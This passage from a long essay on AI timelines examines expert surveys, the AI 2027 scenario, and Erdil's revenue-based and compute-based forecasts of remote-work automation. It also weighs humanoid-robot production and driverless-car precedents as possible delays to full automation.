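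The group's older method based on time horizons and a new one based on AI companies' revenue gave similar dates, which makes Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. This agreement is fairly weak evidence, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods and admit they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Overall, the update made their forecasts slightly earlier.

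Some forecasts change simply because forecasters reconsider them. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one reader first placed their views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After looking more closely at the numbers, they decided they were close to Lifland on both milestones, and added that their views "aren't that stable on reflection". Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for the automated coder were about two years apart at the time.

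Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier, but the dates for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, moved only one year earlier on average. Compared with the 2016 survey, the later surveys gave later dates for 15 of 18 tasks but an earlier date for HLMI. Researchers evidently didn't base their HLMI dates on the tasks that machines still have to master.

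### How accurate have they been?

Nobody can score a forecast of full autonomy in 2045 yet, but some of the same forecasters have made predictions about nearer events.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel seems to have underestimated progress on METR's benchmark. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours, which was already above the public's forecast and 18 minutes short of the experts'.

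The panel's longer forecast may also be too slow. The experts expected an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2030, the superforecasters by 2028 and the public by 2037. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was at most a fifth of its 50% horizon. If the same ratio holds for GPT-6 Astra, whose 50% horizon is a work week, its 80% horizon would be at most about eight hours. This estimate is rough because the November tasks are new and harder, but the experts' 2030 milestone could already be close.

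*AI 2027*, by contrast, predicted faster progress than has occurred. In April 2026 its authors estimated that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and in August they raised the estimate to 70–90%. They think the section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", was very accurate, but that the section on mid-2026 was less accurate because China had not merged its AI projects into a single national effort. These are their own assessments, and the results depend on which measures they include. They calculate that the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, and Kokotajlo thinks it would arrive in early 2028 at 60%.

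Lifland's experience is a reason to distrust such models a little. When *AI 2027* came out, his forecasting model gave December 2028 for a milestone slightly harder than the automated coder. He added time for unknown mistakes in the model and said 2030, which he now thinks was the better forecast. He still adds time, but less than before. Halstead makes a similar correction, lowering the current model's probability of an automated coder from 70% to 60% by January 2030, and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035.

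The heads of AI companies have forecast some of the earliest dates. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes two of these forecasts. In late 2024 Elon Musk, who runs xAI, predicted AI more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. Musk's deadline has passed, and AI still can't do everything a capable office worker does. Amodei's forecast has a year left, but in October 2026 OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

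The experts were wrong about METR's benchmark, but their AGI date may not be equally wrong. Agents do much worse on real work than on benchmarks, so a forecaster could underestimate benchmark scores and still be right that AI won't replace remote workers for decades. But forecasters whose AGI date depends on slow progress in software should probably move it earlier.

### What does a median near 2045 hide?

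In Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 survey, the chance of HLMI reaches 20% by 2031, 50% by 2047 and 80% by 2110. Grace and colleagues put the chance at 10% by 2027. The respondents who gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 therefore also gave it a 20% chance of arriving within eight years of the survey and a 20% chance of taking more than 87 years.

The range is lopsided, with 16 years between the 20% and 50% dates and 63 years between the 50% and 80% dates. Forecasts of AI often have this shape because the arrival date can't be earlier than today but can be almost any number of years away. A more specific reason, according to a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog, is that growth in computing power and in the number of human researchers will slow over time. If AI doesn't arrive during the current rapid growth, each further step will take longer, which spreads the remaining probability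 over many more years.

A group's median also hides disagreement between its members. If half of a group is certain of 2030 and the other half is certain of 2100, averaging their forecasts would give a 50% chance that AI arrives by any given year in between, though nobody expects it to arrive in those years. The real surveys are less extreme, but AI Impacts notes that respondents disagreed a lot. In every survey up to 2023, researchers with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with one from North America. Respondents came no closer to agreeing between 2022 and 2023, and the statistical margin around the average narrowed only because the sample was larger.

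Researchers disagree about whether AGI already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes an online poll of 103 AI researchers by the outlet Cybernews in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said it already exists, another 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it in three to five years. About 4% said that nobody can ever build it. Yet 52% said that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must think both that a breakthrough is necessary and that AGI already exists or is at most five years away. The poll is far too small to represent the field, but it suggests that forecast dates vary partly because people have different systems in mind.

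## How is an interval of about twenty years worked out?

In April 2025, Erdil's median forecast for the full automation of remote work was about 2045, about twenty years away. He and Besiroglu argue for long timelines by counting the abilities AI still lacks. Erdil also extrapolates Nvidia's revenue and compares AI chips with human brains.

### Counting the missing abilities

In the interview with Patel, Besiroglu says that over the previous decade, AI learned to play complex games, then to use language, then to reason abstractly and write code, or about one big ability every three years. Over the same period, the computation used in the largest training runs grew by nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten), so each ability came with roughly a thousandfold increase. He suggests that remote work might also require AI to stay coherent over very long tasks, act independently, and fully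 understand images and sound as well as text.

Three abilities at three years each would take only until about 2034. The estimate is longer because Besiroglu thinks computation can grow by only another three or four orders of magnitude before data centers, power and chip factories take up a sizable share of world output. If each ability requires a thousandfold increase, that is enough for one more. According to Epoch AI, the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and at that pace it would grow by four orders of magnitude in less than six years. The other two abilities would have to come after scaling had slowed.

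The weak point of this argument is how it counts abilities. Acting independently and staying coherent over a long task could easily be one ability, and counting them as one would bring the date forward by years.

Besiroglu said he would change his mind if an AI could finish an arbitrary new video game with no guides online. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 goes some way towards this, though those games are short. He also said he would change his mind if OpenAI earned something like $500 billion. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. At that growth rate, it would reach $500 billion around the end of 2028.

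### The revenue calculation

Erdil argues that people who expect full automation within a few years are extrapolating a trend without specifying which one. No benchmark measures how much remote work AI can automate. The share of US income that goes to workers has changed so little that extending its trend would put full automation a century or more away. He thinks revenue gives the most reliable trend, and prefers Nvidia's because the company reports every quarter and sells chips to both AI labs and large technology companies.

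He then needs the level of revenue that would correspond to full automation of remote work:

1. Workers receive about 60% of US GDP, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of US wages. That comes to about $7.4 trillion a year.
2. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so a naive estimate for the world is $30 trillion.
3. Most countries have fewer such jobs, so he lowers the estimate to $20 trillion.
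4. If Nvidia's revenue keeps growing exponentially, it reaches $20 trillion in seven or eight years, or around 2032.

Erdil doesn't expect growth to hold up for that long, and his main precedent is the dotcom boom. The combined revenue of internet companies doubled every year on average in the 1990s, from less than $1 billion in 1990 to $800 billion in 2000. Since then, he says, it has doubled at most twice more after inflation. (His upper limit of $10 trillion for today's revenue actually allows nearly three doublings, but the slowdown is enormous either way.)

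He also saw signs of a slowdown at Nvidia, whose annualized revenue had grown linearly since early 2023, by about $20 billion every quarter. With linear growth, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, and at that rate Nvidia would need centuries to reach $20 trillion. Erdil considers this far too pessimistic. He prefers a forecast in between, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% at each doubling instead of 50%.

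He gives full automation of remote work within ten years about a 30% chance, because it happens if revenue growth continues. He says the exact size of the slowdown isn't essential, since any slowdown leads to a forecast of several decades. Large slowdowns do, but small ones add only a few years.

### The same calculation with 2026 revenue

Nvidia's growth has sped up since Erdil wrote. Nvidia (2025) reported revenue of $57.0 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2025, up 62% from a year earlier. Revenue for the same quarter of 2026 was $115.8 billion, up 103%. At that rate, annual revenue is about $463 billion, and it would have to double another 5.4 times to reach $20 trillion.

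At one doubling a year, revenue reaches the target in early 2032, about the same date as in Erdil's original straight extrapolation. If growth slows by 30% with each doubling after the next one, the doublings take 1, 1.4, 2.0, 2.9 and 4.2 years, and the remaining fraction of a doubling takes 2.6 years. That adds up to about 14 years, so revenue reaches the target in 2041. If the slowdown starts immediately, the next doubling takes 1.4 years and the target date moves to 2047.

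| Fall in growth rate per doubling | Slowdown starts after the next doubling | Slowdown starts at once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2032 | 2032 |
| 20% | 2036 | 2039 |
| 30%, as Erdil assumes | 2041 | 2047 |
| One third | 2043 | 2052 |
| One half, close to linear growth | 2072 | 2116 |

The dates are also sensitive to the starting revenue. With the previous quarter's $96.2 billion, the dates in the 30% row would be 2042 and 2049, so a single good quarter brought them forward by one or two years. With the revenue of October 2024, the second most recent Nvidia quarter when Erdil wrote, they would be 2053 and 2065. The slowed-down revenue path was therefore later than his own median, so his twenty years can't come from this calculation alone.

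Actual growth doesn't clearly favor either side. Revenue doubled 1.7 times in the two years to October 2026, almost exactly what the 30% rule predicts if the slowdown begins after the first doubling. But growth sped up in the second year, when the rule predicts it should have slowed.

Nvidia expects some slowing. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Gains After-Hours* reports that the company forecasts revenue growth of about 75% for its 2028 fiscal year, up from an earlier forecast of 70%. A drop from 103% to 75% in a bit less than one doubling is roughly the slowdown Erdil assumed. The $130 billion outlook for the next quarter is weaker than it looks because that quarter has an extra week, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Q3 Earnings*. Revenue per week would rise by only about 4%. But Nvidia's forecasts can be too low. It had predicted $108 billion for the quarter in which it earned $115.8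 billion. Nvidia also isn't preparing for a collapse, since its commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity more than tripled in six months, to $390 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

Data from other companies suggest that a 30% slowdown is, if anything, mild. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* cites figures from the investor ICONIQ on fast-growing software companies with revenues above $50 million. Their growth rates tend to fall by a third to a half each time revenue doubles. OpenAI and Anthropic are exceptions. Both kept growing by more than 100% a year at many billions of dollars in revenue, which You and Bye call extremely rare for a technology company with more than $1 billion. Still, the labs' revenue is far below Nvidia's, so their record doesn't show that growth can continue from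 $463 billion to $20 trillion.

Erdil's calculation also holds wages fixed. If the wage bill for remote work instead grows by 4% a year, the date without a slowdown comes only a few months later, but the 2041 date moves to 2051 because revenue is by then growing only slightly faster than wages.

### Is $20 trillion the right target?

The revenue target affects the estimate at least as much as the slowdown does. It assumes that Nvidia's revenue must match everything that remote workers now earn. But businesses would presumably switch to AI because it costs less than their staff, and Nvidia receives only part of what they pay for AI. If Nvidia's revenue under full automation were a tenth of those workers' current wages, the target would be $2 trillion.

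Fortune quotes a much larger number, around $60 trillion a year in total world wages, from the website of Mechanize, Erdil and Besiroglu's company. That includes wages for physical work, so it is a target for automating all labor.

| Annual revenue target | No slowdown | 30% slowdown after the next doubling | 30% slowdown at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2 trillion | 2029 | 2029 or 2030 | 2031 |
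| $20 trillion | 2032 | 2041 | 2047 |
| $60 trillion | 2034 | 2053 | 2064 |

With the lowest target, $2 trillion in revenue, the slowdown hardly matters and every date is within about five years. That isn't a good reason to expect full automation by 2031, because a product could earn that much by being useful, even if it couldn't replace people. As Erdil told Patel, "People pay trillions of dollars for oil."

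There are more specific reasons to doubt that chip revenue tracks automation. Buyers order chips for work they hope AI will do later. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reported in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. If AI doesn't end up doing that work, chip revenue could fall while AI keeps improving. Nvidia's sales also leave out rival chips. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of Google's TPU chips shipped through the manufacturer Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

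Nvidia's revenue has grown much faster than AI's ability to replace staff. It more than tripled in two years, but Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that when Epoch tried six models on its own real work in November 2026, none met its standard for an employee. This doesn't refute Erdil's method, which only needs revenue and automation to arrive at the same time, but nothing in the calculation ensures that they will.

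Mechanize's public statements don't narrow the date much. The Star's *This AI company wants to take your job* (June 2025) reported that Mechanize's founders believe they can eventually automate most white-collar jobs, which is compatible with 2035 or 2045.

### The compute calculation

In his other method, Erdil estimates when there will be enough inference compute, the computation spent on running AI models. He expects AI to need at least as much computation as the brains of current remote workers perform. He assumes a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so all the brains in the world together perform about 10²⁵.

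He then looks twenty years ahead. If the price of computing keeps falling as it has, a dollar will buy about 3 × 10²⁰ operations. With $10 trillion a year to spend, which he calls generous, the world could buy

$$\frac{10^{13} \times 3 \times 10^{20}}{3.15 \times 10^7} \approx 10^{26}$$

operations per second, where the denominator is the number of seconds in a year. That is ten times his estimate for all human brains. He considers this a good default point for AI work to overtake human work in economic importance, since nobody knows whether AI will use computation more or less efficiently than brains do.

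Erdil assumes an interval of about twenty years, finds that computing would be plentiful by the end of it, and judges the date reasonable. Other dates pass the same test. With his figures and the same $10 trillion, the world could match the computing power of all human brains about nine years earlier.

His price trend may also be too slow. Nvidia's H100 chip, the standard unit of AI computing, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and rented for roughly $2 an hour in 2025, which is about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar. To reach 3 × 10²⁰ in twenty years, that number would have to double every 2.7 years. Epoch AI has measured a doubling every 1.7 years since 2023, and at that rate it would reach 3 × 10²⁰ around 2038.

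The number of chips has grown very quickly. Erdil estimated that all Nvidia's data center chips could perform 4 × 10²¹ operations a second at the end of 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that AI chips equivalent to 16 million H100s were running a year later, which could perform about 1.6 × 10²² operations a second. Matching all human brains would still take about 600 times as much computing power, but new capacity has been doubling every nine months.

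The table extends that pace until spending reaches $10 trillion a year, around 2033. After that, computation grows only because prices fall, doubling every 1.7 years. The columns vary how much computation AI needs to do the work of one brain. The bottom row uses Kurzweil's estimate of 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second per brain. The top row counts only remote workers, assuming a fifth of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers could do their jobs from home.

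| Brains to match | AI needs a tenth as much as a brain | AI needs the same | AI needs ten times as much |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 700 million remote workers, 10¹⁵ each | 2028 | 2030 | 2033 |
| Everyone, 10¹⁵ each | 2030 | 2033 | 2039 |
| Everyone, 2 × 10¹⁶ each | 2035 | 2040 | 2046 |

The top row fits Erdil's premise best, because he says AI must match the people who do remote work. He then compares AI with everyone's brains, including children's, farmers' and retired people's, which raises the requirement more than tenfold. Perhaps he wanted a margin for inefficiency, but the higher requirement adds several years.

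These dates show when there would be enough hardware for AI that could do the work, if such AI existed, not when full autonomy would arrive. Kurzweil's calculation also covered only hardware, and Erdil gets from hardware to abilities only by assuming that the two will arrive at about the same time. The table does weaken the claim that a shortage of computation would delay the automation of remote work until 2045. For the shortage to last that long, brains would have to do much more computation than Erdil assumes and AI would have to be much less efficient, or the growth in spending would have to stop soon.

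### How much does each chip earn?

Erdil's evidence that AI isn't more efficient than people is the revenue it brings in. In early 2025 the AI industry earned perhaps a few tens of billions of dollars a year from a few million H100-equivalents, or about $10,000 per chip, which is close to world output per person. He added that revenue per chip hadn't grown since ChatGPT came out, although the models had become far more capable, so the industry's revenue had grown only because it was running more chips. He expected no dramatic increase in revenue per chip before AI automates the whole economy, and wouldn't have been surprised by a fall.

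Revenue per chip was still similar at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably used fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents. You and Bye put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $9 billion, and OpenAI's was probably around $20 billion, judging by its growth between the two Augusts. OpenAI and Anthropic alone therefore brought in at least $7,000 a year per chip, counting the chips used for training.

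The trend now differs between companies. OpenAI's revenue tripled in a year, and Epoch AI says OpenAI's spending on computation is also tripling each year. Since a dollar buys more computation each year, OpenAI's revenue per chip has probably been flat or falling, as Erdil expected. But Anthropic's revenue grew ninefold in 2025, while its spending on computation has been growing about fourfold a year. Even if each dollar bought 49% more computation, Anthropic's revenue per unit of computation would have risen by about half. Its revenue then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026.

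So revenue per chip is no longer flat everywhere, though one company's good year isn't the dramatic increase that would contradict Erdil. Demand might push revenue per chip up further. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, which should let sellers charge more.

Revenue per chip measures what customers pay, which can be much less than what the work is worth to them. So even if revenue per chip were flat, that wouldn't show that AI is only as productive as an average person. Competition keeps prices close to costs, and at $2 an hour a fully used H100 costs about $17,500 a year. If an AI running on it did $100,000 worth of work in that year, rival sellers would still undercut each other until the price was not far above the cost of the chip, unless chips were very scarce.

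### Does an AI worker need as much computation as a brain?

Computers are much more efficient than people at some tasks, but Erdil thinks this advantage shrinks as AI takes on work that evolution has prepared people for (Moravec's paradox). He estimates that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the kind of research done by agents like OpenAI's Deep Research. Agents also produce a lot of intermediate reasoning for each action, which makes them expensive to run. He expects AI to get slower and more expensive as tasks get longer and messier.

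A more recent estimate supports his rough equivalence between a chip and a brain. In October 2026 Epoch AI calculated that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once, using the leading models. If chip sales keep growing at their recent pace, those chips will amount to about 125 million H100-equivalents, so each agent would need roughly 0.75 to 4 H100s.

But an agent can work all week, about four times as many hours as a full-time employee, so those agents would work as many hours as roughly 140 million to 720 million people. The top of that range is about the number of remote workers assumed in the table. Epoch AI adds that with efficient open models, the same chips could run billions of agents. Today's agents can't do the jobs, and agents that can may need bigger models or longer reasoning. But if agents keep using about as much computing power as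 they do now, a shortage of chips doesn't look like a reason for automation to take twenty years.

A deeper objection is that Erdil compares totals, as though AI workers would think at human speed and be about as clever as the people they replace. If a company could run AI at fifty times human speed, with abilities beyond those of its best engineers, it might need only weeks to finish a project that depends on a long chain of ideas. No number of ordinary workers thinking in parallel could match that. Companies would pay a lot for such speed in chip design or drug discovery, and would put scarce chips there first. By the time AI did all remote work, it would already be far better than people in some important fields, and it might have sped up the growth of computing.

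AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* describes a scenario in which, by the end of 2027, a leading AI company uses 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of superintelligent AI. Each copy thinks fifty times as fast as a human, so together they do as much thinking as 50 million people. The scenario differs from Erdil mainly in how efficient it assumes the software is. Real events have moved more slowly than the scenario.

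Besiroglu answers that good reasoning isn't the main limit on the world economy. In his view, growth also needs new supply chains, complementary inventions in other industries, and demand for the products. If so, making a few thinkers extremely fast would achieve little until the rest of the economy caught up. This seems right for an industry that has to build factories or run trials on patients. It is less convincing for work done mostly on computers, although Erdil argues that even AI research needs a lot of computation for experiments.

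Erdil accepts that AI workers will eventually produce more than people per unit of computation. A developer can train a model once and run any number of copies, and the copies can replace the most productive workers instead of average ones. He expects these advantages to matter most after AI has automated much of the economy. His critics expect them to matter earlier, because companies can use them in a few valuable fields long before AI can do every remote job.

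## Could physical work delay full autonomy?

AI can automate remote work without robots. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), full automation of labor (FAOL) and self-sufficient AI also include physical work. In their 2026 debate, Cotra and Lee disagreed about how much longer that will take. Lee gave self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. His median was 50 years, and he saw a 10% or 20% chance that it never arrives. Cotra thought it more likely than not within 10 years, and she wrote in Planned Obsolescence that it might arrive within five.

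Lee and Cotra disagree mostly about robots. Lee wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years, but he doubts that there would be enough good robots for it to control. Cotra's forecast assumes that companies automate physical work and software at the same time, and that AI becomes much more intelligent as they do.

Some of Lee's arguments matter only for self-sufficient AI. HLMI and FAOL require capable hands and low running costs, but they don't require 100 million robots to exist.

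### Hands and touch

Cotra pointed out that companies already make humanoid robots by the thousand, but that the robots aren't very useful. She asked whether the problem is their bodies or their brains, and leans towards brains. If she's right, better AI could make a lot of existing robots useful fairly quickly. Lee thinks the bodies fall short too. Dancing is easy for a robot compared with picking something up without crushing it, which a human hand can do because it has a huge number of touch sensors and can apply just the right force.

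The roboticist Rodney Brooks makes the case about touch in much more detail in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. He calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to replace manual workers within decades. Developers hope that robots will learn dexterity from huge amounts of data, as AI learned to recognize speech, label images and write. Brooks replies that in all three cases engineers first put the raw data into a form that kept the important information. Speech systems, for example, split sound into frequency bands, using methods that came partly from telephone engineering. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, send it and play it back. The robot makers Figure and Tesla train their humanoids on videos of people's hands, which leave out the forces.

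Brooks illustrates the importance of touch with an experiment from Roland Johansson's lab in Sweden. A woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

But she did light the match. A robot that took four times as long as a person could make up for it by working all 168 hours of the week, about four times a normal working week. Brooks thinks current methods won't learn such tasks at all, so he answers that his argument doesn't depend on speed. The woman could also still feel forces in the rest of her hand and had learned the skill with full sensation, which gave her a big advantage over a robot.

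Language models give some reason to doubt Brooks's argument. Many researchers believed that a machine couldn't master language without experiencing the world that words refer to, and Brooks admits that the models' success surprised him. But those models could learn from most of the internet, and there's no similar store of data on how things feel to the touch.

New hands may start to fill that gap. City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* (2026) describes the OmniHand 3 Ultra as the first robot hand in the industry with touch sensing over its whole surface. Its maker, a spin-off of the Chinese robot company AgiBot, has produced more than 15,000 hands of various kinds. That doesn't show that any of them are dexterous. According to Brooks, the commonest robot hand is still a pair of parallel fingers, a design from the mid-1960s, and no hand with jointed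 fingers has been strong and durable enough for real industrial use. (He isn't a neutral observer, as his own company sells wheeled warehouse robots, and investors have asked him why it doesn't make humanoids.)

Brooks's objection applies to robots that can step into any manual job without changes to the workplace, but self-sufficient AI doesn't need such robots. Lee conceded that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the world's machines, perhaps with bigger knobs. So poor hands are a bigger obstacle to FAOL, which includes the work of nurses and electricians, than to an AI population that can build factories to suit its robots.

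### Wear and repair

Lee also doubts that robots will last. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. He compares this to flight, where airplanes outperform birds in some respects, but nobody knows how to build a machine that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can land on a branch.

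Cotra replied that AI might not need ordinary robots, because systems far more intelligent than people could direct laboratory research towards tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks something like this could work but might take decades to develop. There's no trend to extrapolate, so the forecast depends almost entirely on how quickly a superintelligent AI could invent new technology.

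Ordinary robots wouldn't have to match the human body anyway. They could keep their numbers up as long as each did more useful work in its lifetime than it took to make. Suppose a robot works for $T$ hours before it wears out, a share $r$ of that time goes to repairing robots, and making a new one takes $c$ hours of robot labor, including the mining, the parts and the power. The population can grow only if

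$$(1-r)\,T > c$$

As a made-up example, if robots spend 10% of their lifetime on repairs and need 2,000 hours to make another robot, one that lasts 10,000 hours has 9,000 hours for useful work, more than enough to replace itself. One that lasts 2,000 hours has only 1,800, so the population shrinks. Frequent breakdowns are therefore tolerable if robots can fix them quickly, as long as each robot lasts long enough to build its replacement.

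Price also matters while people are still buying the robots. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) reports that AgiBot had nearly 2 billion yuan ($300 million) in revenue in the first half of 2026 and shipped 9,700 humanoids. That is about $30,000 per robot, a rough ceiling on the average price, since some of the revenue presumably came from other products and services. At $30,000, a robot that lasts 10,000 hours costs $3 an hour before power and repairs, and one that lasts 1,000 hours costs $30 an hour. AgiBot told Global Times that mass production and long-term maintenance are "entirely separate challenges" from building a working prototype.

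### What humanoid robots do now

Humanoid robot shipments are growing fast. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counted more than 22,000 in the first half of the year and projected more than 50,000 for all of 2026, about three times the 2025 total. Another 16,000 shipped in the third quarter, according to IT Home's Chinese news report *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). These counts don't measure how long the robots run between failures, which would best test Lee's objection.

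Other counts for the first half range from 19,100 humanoids worldwide, in TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026), to over 40,000 from China alone, according to a Chinese industry group cited in World Journal's *全球人形機器人 中包辦97%產量* (2026). Definitions may explain part of the difference. Brooks predicted that humanoids would get wheels and still be called humanoids, and El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) reports that the manufacturer Unitree objects to AgiBot counting robots on wheels.

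Few of these robots do the kind of work that Cotra and Lee were discussing. El Diario Web reports that 33.6% are used for entertainment, 27% for research and producing training data, 19% for guiding visitors in public places, 12.8% for manufacturing and 4.9% for logistics. So only about 4,000 of the 22,000 robots went to factories and warehouses. A Counterpoint analyst quoted by IT Home says such uses are still at the proof-of-concept stage.

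The evidence on unfamiliar tasks is mostly demonstrations. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson on the usual training method, in which people steer a robot through a 10- to 30-second activity hundreds of times and a neural network learns to imitate them. Holson guesses that this makes robots accurate to one to three centimeters, enough for folding towels. Newer systems combine a model that turns images and instructions into movements with a "world model" that predicts what will happen next. Counterpoint Research says this lets robots do new tasks with few or no examples, and that Galbot, another Chinese manufacturer, showed that its robots could adapt quickly on a battery maker's production lines. Counterpoint gives no success rates for either claim. Galbot's move from trials to daily work in pharmacies is a better sign, as IT Home notes that constant use there exposes faults that laboratory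 tests miss.

### How long would 100 million robots take?

Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired robots. Cotra asked whether he would extrapolate if everyone agreed the bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year. He said manufacturing growth is quite predictable once it starts, but progress on repairability isn't.

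If output is $q$ in the first year and grows by a factor of $g$ each year, the total after $n$ years is

$$q\,\frac{g^n-1}{g-1}$$

If output starts at 10,000 robots a year and doubles every year, the total passes 100 million after 13.3 years. If output takes two years to double, $g$ is about 1.41 and it takes 24 years. For the 10,000 start, the table counts 2025 as the first year. That figure is slightly low, since the research firm Omdia put 2025 shipments at about 13,000, as reported in TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026). The last column starts from Counterpoint Research's projection for 2026.

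| Growth in yearly output | 100 million, from 10,000 in 2025 | 100 million, from 50,000 in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Triples every year, as in 2026 | 2034 | 2033 |
| Doubles every year | 2038 | 2036 |
| Doubles every 1.3 years | 2041 | 2039 |
| Doubles every two years | 2049 | 2045 |

(The 1.3 years comes from a forecast in TechNode's report on the first half of 2026, which has shipments rising from 60,000 in 2026 to 500,000 in 2030.)

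These totals include every robot ever built, and some will have worn out. Fast growth in production limits the delay this causes. Even if every robot lasted only a year, annual doubling would mean that half of all robots ever made were still working, so the date would slip by one year. With two-year doubling, it would slip by about three and a half years.

Any delay also depends on how many robots are needed. Cotra spoke of millions of bodies for an AI civilization of reasonable size. If 50,000 robots are made in 2026 and annual production doubles every year, the total made would reach 5 million in 2032. If production doubles every two years, the total would reach 5 million in 2036. Both dates are within or very close to her ten years.

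Annual doubling until 2036 would be an enormous industrial effort. In the final year, manufacturers would have to make about 51 million robots, which would cost $1.5 trillion at $30,000 each. Car makers build more vehicles than that every year, so the number isn't physically absurd, but buyers would need a good reason to buy that many robots.

The calculation mostly supports Lee's estimate that scaling up would take 10 to 20 years. At least 30 years of his 50-year median must therefore come from other causes, mainly the wait for a robot worth making in such numbers. Cotra and Lee disagree about whether today's humanoids mark the start of the trend, and the answer affects the date far more than the doubling time does.

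### The precedent of driverless cars

Lee's caution comes from years of reporting on machines that seemed nearly ready. About six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots from Starship were delivering lunches. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company is now far bigger, but the robots still aren't everywhere. He suspects that they needed more engineering to be reliable and people to maintain them, and that profit margins were low.

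Driverless cars have a longer record. In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened rides with nobody at the wheel to the general public in October 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area.

Lee says that about ten years ago Waymo's software already handled 99% of cases correctly, and people tried to extrapolate to 99.99%. That improvement requires a hundredfold reduction in errors, and the remaining errors get harder to study as they become rarer. A developer needs 10,000 cases to see a hundred failures at 99%, but a million cases at 99.99%, and those failures may have little in common.

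Waymo's robotaxi service grew quickly once the cars worked. Liberal.gr's *Waymo*, a Greek news report, says weekly paid rides rose from 50,000 in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, with a fleet of about 3,000 cars. Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026) reports that the service had reached 15 US cities by October. Recent growth in California was slower. Hubbard (2026) calculates in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week there in September, 50% more than a year earlier but only 8% more than in April. Between April and September, it had stopped using freeways for over two months.

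Uber completed about 13.5 billion trips in 2025, roughly 500 times Waymo's yearly rate in March 2026. Waymo would match that total in five more years if it kept growing as fast as it did from 2024 to 2026, but it would need more than fifteen if it grew 50% a year. Expanding that much would also take a lot of money. The part of Alphabet that includes Waymo and several smaller businesses lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter, according to Infobae.

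Waymo's cars still need human help. The company wouldn't tell Congress how often, but it reports some numbers to California's regulator. From July to September, its remote staff helped a stopped car 161,824 times, or 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, the same rate as in the previous quarter. The average passenger trip was 4.25 miles, so if cars need help equally often with and without passengers, about 2% of trips involve such a stop.

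According to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), Waymo says its remote helpers have never driven its cars on US roads. Some can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 miles an hour to get out of a traffic lane, but Waymo says they have done so only in training. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, replies that all robotaxis effectively have remote drivers, and that what matters is whether the car and its helper are safe together. Brooks adds that "self-driving" used to mean that a person chose the destination and then never had to intervene, and now means only that the driver's seat is empty.

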